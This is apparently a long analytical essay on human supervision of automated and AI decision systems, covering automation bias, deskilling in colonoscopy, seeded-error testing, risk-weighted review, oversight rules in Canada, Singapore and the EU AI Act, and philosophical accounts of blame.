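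Automation bias also involves checking too little or disregarding contrary evidence. The eye-tracking experiment is better evidence of this than the others, because the readers had found many of the same cancers without help. Warning physicians about machines will not help much if they would have made the same mistake on a senior colleague's advice. They may need a way to check advice from any source.

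The label can matter in other settings. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed identical recommended grades for the same student work, but some believed the grades came from an AI algorithm and others believed they came from a human grader. When a grade seemed too harsh, the experts raised it more if they believed an AI had proposed it.

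This is close to the opposite of automation bias. The experts apparently felt freer to overrule a machine than a colleague. They may have differed from the physicians because a teacher can read an essay and decide what grade it deserves, whereas a physician who lacks the relevant knowledge has no basis for questioning the advice. Whether the larger corrections were better depends on whether the proposed grades were too harsh.

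A school that wants its staff to apply one standard could hide the source of a recommendation until they have graded the work. In a hospital, hiding the source would prevent doctors from taking account of how often it is wrong.

### Losing the skill to object

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

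Zhou mainly cautions that the study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall, even though the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. The later group contained more men, in whom the doctors found adenomas more often, but this would have raised the detection rate. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. If they had just started working faster, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

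A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no clear sign that they had lost or gained skill.

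The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one. They also exclude growths under 5 millimetres, so they would not show a loss confined to those.

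A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that they kept getting better at detecting adenomas, even when they were not using the software. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without the software found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's overall detection rate could stay high while the more important skill of finding cancer deteriorated.

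The evidence so far suggests skill loss but is far from conclusive. A hospital can check for it now, before better studies arrive, by having its doctors do some examinations without the software and tracking their results.

### Staff who know and still follow

Some supervisors follow a recommendation they know is objectionable. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans.

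The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but these participants were as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

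Participants may have followed the discriminatory advice because it paid better, rather than through inattention. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and in the researchers' own checks the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (over 91% compared with 84.5%). In later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

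Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but they point to a problem that breaks and reminders will not solve. An employee who expects the company to reward a profitable choice may notice the discrimination and approve it anyway. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks an output not benefit from approving it, and that employers drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny.

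### Why a low override rate proves little

Institutions can easily count how often staff override a machine's recommendations. A very low rate can result from a good machine and a careful supervisor, although critics often take it as proof of rubber-stamping. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 10,000 cases. A perfect supervisor overrides exactly those 50, a rate of 0.5%. Someone who overrides 50 cases at random has the same rate but catches only 0.25 errors on average.

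A high override rate is also poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors. The bail judges and the child-welfare workers both overrode their programs often, but most of the judges made the results worse, while the workers often had good reason to override.

A court can learn more by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the Wisconsin experiment did. There, the judge agreed with the score only slightly more often when it was shown, so in most cases of agreement the judge would have reached the same answer without it. If officials disagreed with a score in 30% of cases when they could not see it but in only 1% when they could, the score would clearly be changing their decisions. To find out whether it was improving them, the institution would still need to know which decisions were right.

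Trends can also be a warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when cases are more complex. A fall in overrides could mean that reviewers have stopped objecting or that the machine has improved.

### Comparing the remedies

A common proposal is to make supervisors record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should keep its answer from swaying them, and it leaves a record of how often they were right without help. However, the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* gained somewhat less from the AI's opinion when they saw it after forming their own than when they saw it first. That experiment measured average accuracy, so judging first might still protect people from the occasional bad recommendation. But judging first can also lead them to ignore the machine, as the breast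 radiologists mostly did. It also saves no time, so a busy department might require it only for a random sample of cases.

Breaks and rotation are meant to reduce fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which also keeps them in practice. This is sensible, but the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that alternating is enough to preserve skill. After the centres introduced the software, doctors worked both with and without it, depending at random on the date of the examination, and their unassisted detection rate still fell.

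Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because people who share a task tend to rely on each other and make less effort. Minimum review times are even weaker. A time log can show that an official who approved a long file after three seconds did not read it, but it cannot confirm that an official who waited the required two minutes spent them reading the file.

In *AI bias may impair accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch's suggestions include displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. An older experiment supports the last suggestion. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

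Another remedy is to show people which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating produced by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

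That is a useful gain for a simple intervention, though the trial cannot show which cue was responsible. The traffic light may have helped by supplying a second opinion rather than by making physicians more attentive. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could turn green on a wrong answer and make the physician even less likely to question it.

### Seeded errors

None of these remedies shows whether the supervisor catches errors in daily work. Seeding the work with known errors tests this more directly. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. A hospital could mix recommendations it knows to be wrong with real ones, as long as it removed them before they could affect a patient.

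Suppose the hospital seeds 60 errors and its radiologists catch every one. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)^60, which falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. As with the chip tests, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 4.9%. If the radiologists miss one of the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

This result applies only to errors like the ones the hospital seeded. Those 60 could all have been obvious, like a piece of bone marked as a tumour, while obvious errors make up only 40% of the machine's real mistakes. Radiologists who catch every obvious error but only a quarter of the plausible ones would then catch 55% of the real mistakes. A better test would use mistakes the machine has actually made, including plausible ones that were discovered only later.

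The result also describes the group more than any one radiologist. If 20 radiologists each saw three of the 60 errors, one who caught all three could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. The hospital also has to count false overrides as well as misses.

Seeding errors also changes the behavior it is meant to measure. A machine that is wrong in 0.2% of cases makes 20 real errors in 10,000. Adding 60 seeded errors makes errors four times as common, which should keep supervisors more alert but may also make them too suspicious. If a missed error and a false override are equally harmful, the evidence threshold β from the break-even calculation is 499 without the seeds and about 125 with them. Supervisors who adjust to the errors they encounter will therefore object on weaker evidence than the real error rate justifies, and overturn more right answers. A hospital can limit this by telling staff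 roughly how many errors it seeds, and can check for it by comparing false overrides in periods with and without seeding.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a seeded error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may later use the data to judge performance. Staff who fear for their jobs could then learn to recognise the test cases instead of looking for errors, for instance by noticing that a test patient has no earlier scans.

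## Raising the demands on the supervisor as the risk rises

Careful checking takes time, and people cannot keep it up for long, so an institution has to decide which cases need it most. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, 2026) gives the usual answer that high-risk systems need more formal and robust supervision, while a lighter approach may be enough for the rest. This leaves open whether supervisors should examine grave cases more closely or overrule the machine more readily in them. The case for closer examination is much stronger.

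### Expected loss and inductive risk

The expected loss from a machine's answer is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm an error would do. An answer with a 2% chance of error and a harm of 1 has an expected loss of 0.02. If the harm is 1,000, an answer with only a 0.1% chance of error has an expected loss of 1, which is 50 times as much. A supervisor with a catch rate of c removes a share c of that loss, so an hour of checking does most good where it raises

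e × c × H

the most, with e as the chance of error and H as the harm. That will usually be in grave cases, unless the errors there are so plausible that an hour's study would not reveal them.

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner reached a similar conclusion in 1953. He argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis always risk being wrong, so how much evidence they need depends on how bad the mistake would be. They should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes "inductive risk".

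Let A be the harm of accepting a wrong answer, R the harm of rejecting a right one, and p the chance that the answer is wrong. Accepting it is the better choice if p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, which means

p < R / (A + R)

If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, as it might be with belt buckles, a supervisor should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly accepting a drug does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the supervisor should accept it only when the chance of error is below about 0.1%.

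Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. A supervisor cannot do this, because the output either takes effect or it doesn't. But designers can apply Jeffrey's idea by having the machine display a well-calibrated probability instead of a verdict, so that the supervisor can apply different thresholds to different cases.

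The limit depends only on the ratio between the two harms. If missing a tumour and operating on a healthy patient each do a harm of 1,000, the limit is 50%, the same as for the belt buckles. High stakes therefore justify overruling the machine on weaker evidence only if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

The value of finding out more, however, grows with the stakes. Suppose a further test costs 1 unit and would correct one decision in 100. If a wrong decision does 1 unit of harm, the test saves 0.01 units on average, which is less than it costs. If a wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm, the test saves 10 units on average, even if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Grave cases therefore justify more checking whenever checking can improve the decision, but they justify more overriding only in some circumstances.

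### How to spend 500 hours

In a hypothetical example, an office has 500 hours to review 10,000 machine decisions, of which 2% are wrong. An error causes 1 unit of harm in each of the 9,000 minor cases, 20 in each of the 900 moderate cases, and 1,000 in each of the 100 serious cases. Without review, the expected harm is 0.02 × (9,000 + 18,000 + 100,000) = 2,540 units.

If the office divides its time equally, every case gets three minutes. Suppose that this is enough to catch 20% of the errors. The review then avoids 508 units of loss. The office could instead spend the same 500 hours like this:

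| Cases reviewed | Time for each | Hours | Errors caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 grave cases | 60 minutes | 100 | 80% | 1,600 |
| All 900 middling cases | 20 minutes | 300 | 60% | 216 |
| 600 of the 9,000 light cases | 10 minutes | 100 | 40% | about 5 |
| Total | | 500 | | about 1,821 |

The second plan avoids more than three times as much harm as the equal plan, even though it catches about 17 of 200 errors on average, compared with the equal plan's 40. A manager who measured only the share of errors caught would wrongly conclude that the second plan was worse.

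The advantage depends on reviewers finding more errors when they have more time. If they caught 20% of the errors however long they looked, the second plan would avoid only about 474 units, slightly less than the equal plan. An office should therefore test whether its staff catch more in an hour than in three minutes, for instance by seeding errors of each kind. It also has to identify the grave cases before review, which is easy if the harm depends on the kind of decision and hard if it depends on something in the file.

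The calculation also leaves out false overrides. Suppose that reviewers overturn 1% of the right answers under either plan, and that each mistaken override does as much harm as an uncorrected error in the same case. The mistaken overrides then do about 1,245 units of harm under the equal plan, which makes it worse than no review. Under the second plan they do about 1,162, which leaves a net gain of about 659. Most of that harm comes from the grave cases, where one mistaken override does 1,000 units.

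The office also would not see the benefit every year. The 100 grave cases contain two errors on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. In such a year, reviewers would spend 100 hours on them without preventing anything, and someone would probably propose cutting the review time.

The hours spent on light cases avoid only five units of loss. They are mainly useful for showing whether the machine has become less reliable, or whether some cases are more serious than the office assumed. The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), recommends raising the sampling rate where the risk is higher or the machine less confident, and drawing samples that would reveal worse results for particular groups. It also warns that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. In the example, nobody checks the machine's decisions about 8,400 people, and 168 of those decisions are wrong.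 A light error may still matter to the person it affects, so an office that samples needs an easy way for people to complain.

### A trial of giving some cases a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a version of this idea. Ordinary screening gives every mammogram two readers, but in the trial the AI's risk score determined which mammograms got both. The interim results showed a 44% cut in workload. If workload means the number of readings, this implies that roughly one woman in eight still had two readers.

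*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

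These results are good evidence that a screening programme can use one reader instead of two for most women without missing more cancers. They do not show how much the allocation itself contributed, because the software also marked suspicious spots and the trial had no comparison group in which the women who got two readers were chosen at random. The trial also did not test the software alone, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist added.

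The score is also limited as a guide to where people should look because it estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, rather than how likely the software is to be wrong about her. If the software overlooks a tumour, it may give the image a low score, and the woman then loses the second reader who might have found it. One radiologist still reads her mammogram, and a hospital could also guard against this by giving a random sample of low-scoring images a second reading.

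### Six demands that can rise

An institution can make supervision stricter in several ways, each of which addresses a different failure. Adding a second reviewer, for example, helps little if neither reviewer has time to read the file.

*Competence* matters most when an error looks right to anyone without specialist knowledge. EDPS gives the example of scans that only a trained radiologist can judge. It also describes a risk score for severe partner violence in the Basque Country, which judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret and some followed uncritically. For the most serious cases, an institution may need its best specialists rather than whoever is on duty.

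*Time* for review should depend on the judgement a case requires. The EDPS notes that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a picture shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. Its checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during a review, and a pause after harrowing decisions.

*Independence* means that neither the machine's answer nor the employer's interests should decide the outcome in advance. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent demands for repayment. According to EDPS, staff were supposed to review the demands, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review. More training would not have solved a problem caused by the targets.

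*A second person* can review the first person's decision or judge the same case without knowing that decision. EDPS notes that review suits work with time for reflection, while separate judgment keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. For decisions with legal effects, the checklist includes independent review by more than one person and a procedure for settling disagreements.

*Authority to stop* is the right to halt the entire system, not just change one decision, without fear of reprisal. It is on the checklist because somebody has to be able to stop a system that repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS says the group had no power to change how the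 regulator applied the algorithm.

Even a formal power to override may be useless if managers resent its use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

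*Records* can reveal a pattern, though they rarely help with the case at hand. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected for many wrong scores without realising that the program was faulty. Logging their overrides and examining them together might have exposed the fault sooner. The EDPS wants institutions to record and analyse every override and to audit a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, including favourable ones.

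None of these can make up for a bad system. The checklist advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. If a system were wrong half the time and reviewers caught 80% of its errors, they would still miss errors in 10% of all decisions.

### When the machine is best at the gravest cases

A serious objection is that machines may outperform people most in the highest-risk cases, because developers have good reason to put most effort into tasks such as detecting cancers or preventing crashes. If they succeed, the rule of adding more human control as the risk rises gives people the most control over decisions where their judgment is weakest compared with the machine's. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published in a Polish law firm's *In Principle*, reports a related doubt among critics of AI regulation, who regularly question whether people can properly oversee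 a machine that exceeds their abilities.

The objection is right about overriding. Suppose the machine in the example is wrong in only 0.2% of the 100 grave cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents a loss of 160 units on average. But if that reviewer also overturns 1% of the right answers, and each mistaken override loses 1,000 units, the average loss from those overrides is 998 units, so the hour of careful review makes the expected result much worse.

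The office can keep the review and change who may overrule the machine. It could require a second reviewer to confirm every objection, or let either of two reviewers block the machine's answer. If the reviewers judge independently and equally well, the average net loss avoided in the 100 grave cases is as follows:

| Who can overturn the answer | Rejecting a right answer costs 1,000 | Rejecting a right answer costs 10 |
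|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | −838 | +150 |
| Two reviewers, who must agree | +118 | +128 |
| Either of two reviewers | −1,794 | +172 |

When both mistakes are equally serious, blocking an answer only if both reviewers object is the only one of these arrangements that helps. It adds little work, because the first reviewer objects in only about one case in 100 and the second checks only those cases. When a needless rejection does little harm, it is better to let either reviewer block the answer. A rule that just requires "two people" could mean either arrangement, and the wrong one can be worse than having no reviewer.

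The gain from requiring two reviewers to agree depends heavily on whether their mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer wrongly confirmed half of the first one's mistaken objections, the false-override rate would be 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and the arrangement would do net harm again. Two doctors with the same training may well be suspicious of the same unfamiliar answer. Hiding the first reviewer's objections from the second, or giving the second different evidence, would help.

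A doctor who doubts the machine can also order a biopsy or another test instead of overriding it. That takes time, so it works better for a slow-growing tumour than for a stroke.

The objection also depends on knowing how accurate the machine is in grave cases. A low overall error rate does not show this, because most cases are usually light. By the same method as for the chip tests, 100 grave cases without an error show only that the error rate in such cases is probably below about 3%. To show that it is below 0.2%, the office would need about 1,500 grave cases in a row without an error. At 100 a year, that would take 15 years, though the office might be able to test the machine on old cases with known outcomes.

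Some people would keep human control even if it made decisions less accurate. *In Principle* traces the European Union's requirement of oversight to respect for human autonomy, and argues that only people can understand the wider context in which a system operates. These reasons may justify giving a person the final decision on whether to use the machine at all. They are weaker reasons for letting one person overrule a machine's more accurate diagnosis, because the patient's autonomy also matters and the patient may well prefer the accurate diagnosis.

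### What the rules require

Regulators have turned the general principle into quite different rules. The simplest is in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The framework has a grid with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. A company places its system on the grid and then chooses whether a person decides, a person monitors and can take over, or the system acts alone.

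An online shop can recommend food without human review, because customers still decide what to buy. The ride-hailing company Grab also left human review out of matching drivers with passengers. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, and a poor match rarely endangers anyone. Reviewing one minute's allocations, at three minutes each, would take over 250 hours. Suade Labs, which makes financial reporting software, kept a person involved in decisions because mistakes could be expensive and took expert knowledge to recognise.

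The grid's two axes, probability and severity of harm, are the two factors in expected loss, but the grid does not multiply them or measure whether a person would improve the result. PDPC adds that companies may consider whether harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. Its example is high-speed financial trading, where a person could not approve each trade. That is realistic, but a company could use speed as a reason to drop the human check from a dangerous system. For safety-critical systems, PDPC therefore advises that a person should be able to take control or that the system should be able to shut down safely.

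Canada's rules for federal agencies are more specific. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns each system to one of four levels, according to how serious and how lasting its effects are. Before the amendments of June 2025, it required the following:

| Level | Likely effects | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone | No special approval |
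| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | The deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

Training requirements also increase with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, where the department must be able to verify that staff completed them. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and the testing and monitoring of systems. In a 2024 draft of changes to the directive, the government proposed that departments document human overrides and use them to identify faults.

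The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department cannot escape these duties by having an official make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* makes clear that safeguards do not lower a system's level. Both rules seem wise, because an official's signature guarantees little. But the requirement of a human final decision at Levels III and IV is open to the objection about superior machines, because it applies even when the system decides better than the official.

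The European Union's AI Act imposes its oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

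- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that even using it as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention review time or independence, although "support" could arguably include enough time to do the job.

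The Act also never explicitly requires deployers to have a person oversee the system while they use it. Read literally, it specifies only whom they should choose. *In Principle* nevertheless concludes that the duty exists. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures, and the Act's preamble treats human oversight as necessary for safety. This reading is more convincing because otherwise a developer would have to build controls that nobody had to use.

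The Act requires verification by two people only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so either of them can block it. This suits cases where acting on a false match, perhaps by detaining an innocent person, is much worse than missing a true one. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, allows the system's operator to be one of the two and suggests that automatically logging both verifications can be enough. That keeps the rule practical, but a log cannot prove that the second person examined the match before confirming it.

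The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under European or national law. In these areas, a false match could deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay. The exemption is not limited to emergencies, when police may have to act before a second person can check the match.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August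 2030 either way.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly bought time. That time will help human oversight only if somebody works out how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A regulator could start by asking for catch rates and false-override rates in the most serious cases.

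A US rule works in the opposite direction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the advice and are not meant to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, whatever explanation it provides, so the breast radiologists' tool would not qualify.

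Here the law requires less of the machine because a person can check it. The test resembles Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation is useful if it helps people verify the answer. A program that recommends a drug and shows the relevant guideline and laboratory results gives the doctor something to check, even if its inner workings are opaque, whereas a bare risk score does not. But a doctor who can review the basis for advice may still not notice what is wrong with the advice, like the trainees who missed most of the flaws in GPT-4o's answers.

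## Judging whether trust in the machine morally excuses the supervisor

Moral blame depends on what a person could know and do at the time, and an opaque system can reduce both. When a doctor approves a machine's wrong advice and a patient suffers, the rules on oversight therefore do not settle whether the doctor is to blame. A doctor can follow every rule and still have no realistic way to notice the error.

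### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have known, what they were doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates the need for control with a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and a sandstorm blocks the view. If the vehicle fell into a hole, it would be unfair to blame the technician.

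*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that responsibility requires knowledge with the example of someone who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. That person knowingly flipped a switch but did not knowingly hurt anyone. People can therefore be responsible for an act under one description, such as flipping a switch, but not under another, such as electrocuting a neighbour.

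A supervisor can usually overrule an opaque system. A radiologist, for example, can always ignore the mark it puts on a mammogram. But some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. Others let the supervisor decide but leave her little control over the outcome, because she has no way of telling which option will help the patient.

Lack of knowledge is probably the more common problem. Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a human resources manager whose hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. The system is biased against Black women, but an accreditation gives Herbert good reason to think it is fair. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her. They conclude that he may be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

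### Excuses and justifications

Someone with an excuse did something wrong but is not to blame for it, whereas someone with a justification did the right thing, even if it turned out badly. Herbert has an excuse, because discriminating against April was wrong but he could not have known that he was doing it. Baum and colleagues also describe something closer to a justification. Suppose a company uses the least biased hiring system anyone could build, and the system decides much better than people would but still treats a few applicants unfairly. The company has arguably done nothing wrong by using it.

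A supervisor with a justification should do the same again in a similar case, whereas one with an excuse should act differently after learning the facts. A person who follows a machine with a much better record has a justification by Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" standard, even when the machine errs. If the vendor invented that record and the person could not have found out, the person has only an excuse. The victim has a complaint in either case, though perhaps not against the supervisor.

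### A test for excuses

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person to reduce a system's risks effectively:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
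- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, whatever their intentions. These conditions can therefore also be used to judge excuses. A supervisor who lacked one of them may have an excuse, but a supervisor who only had bad intentions does not. For example, a racist who overrides a university's admissions software to keep out applicants of colour is an ineffective overseer and fully to blame. The Italian and German professionals who followed a discriminatory AI's advice had no excuse either, if they understood the warning and followed the advice because it paid better.

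Some supervisors only seem to meet the conditions. A stop button that does not work gives the supervisor no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option". Watching a fleet of automated vehicles may be so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, and then the supervisor lacks self-control. Having very little time does not always remove responsibility. Sterz and colleagues count slamming a stop button by reflex as a real decision, but a person with only a few seconds may not learn enough to know that they should press it.

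Anyone applying the test also has to ask why a condition was missing. A doctor who skipped the training on a system cannot use her resulting ignorance as an excuse, because she is to blame for skipping it. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing". The conditions are also matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough. Two people could therefore apply the test to the same doctor and disagree, but they would be able to identify the point of disagreement.

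### When nobody seems to be responsible

Matthias argues that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Normally, a manufacturer specifies how a product will behave, and the user accepts responsibility on that basis. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that changes its own behaviour after delivery fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and such a lift has to make some mistakes to learn. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a machine that nobody could sufficiently control.

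He also doubts that adding a supervisor would always help, because people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too quickly. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, which is useful because no expert is available there to check it.

One could instead blame whoever chose to build, buy or use the system. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he thinks that statistics about a machine's errors do not settle who is responsible for a particular error. This seems to dismiss the statistics too quickly. A hospital that adopts a system with a 2% error rate cannot predict which patients will suffer, but it can predict about 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and it can be to blame for accepting that number carelessly.

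However, tracing does not always find someone at fault. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* describes developers who tested a hiring system for bias and found none, and a company that relied on an independent certificate. The bias appeared only for a rare combination of race and gender. Baum and colleagues add that when many people each contribute a little, it may be impossible to say who is at fault, or no one may be at fault.

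They give two reasons to avoid such gaps. Someone who expects blame has an incentive to be careful, and a victim like April should be able to demand an apology from somebody. They contrast her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame because no human was involved.

Neither reason supports blaming a supervisor who could not have noticed the error. The threat of blame would not help them catch it and might encourage them to override the machine on a hunch. April may be owed an apology and compensation, but the company can provide both. Baum and colleagues themselves allow that leaving a gap may be acceptable when victims receive compensation.

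### Whether the supervisor needs the machine's reasons

Baum and colleagues would often close the gap by leaving the decision to a person and giving that person the system's reasons. In a second version of their example, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system does not. She has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his decision arbitrary whatever he decides. He could ignore the system whenever its ranking differed from his, but then it would be of little use.

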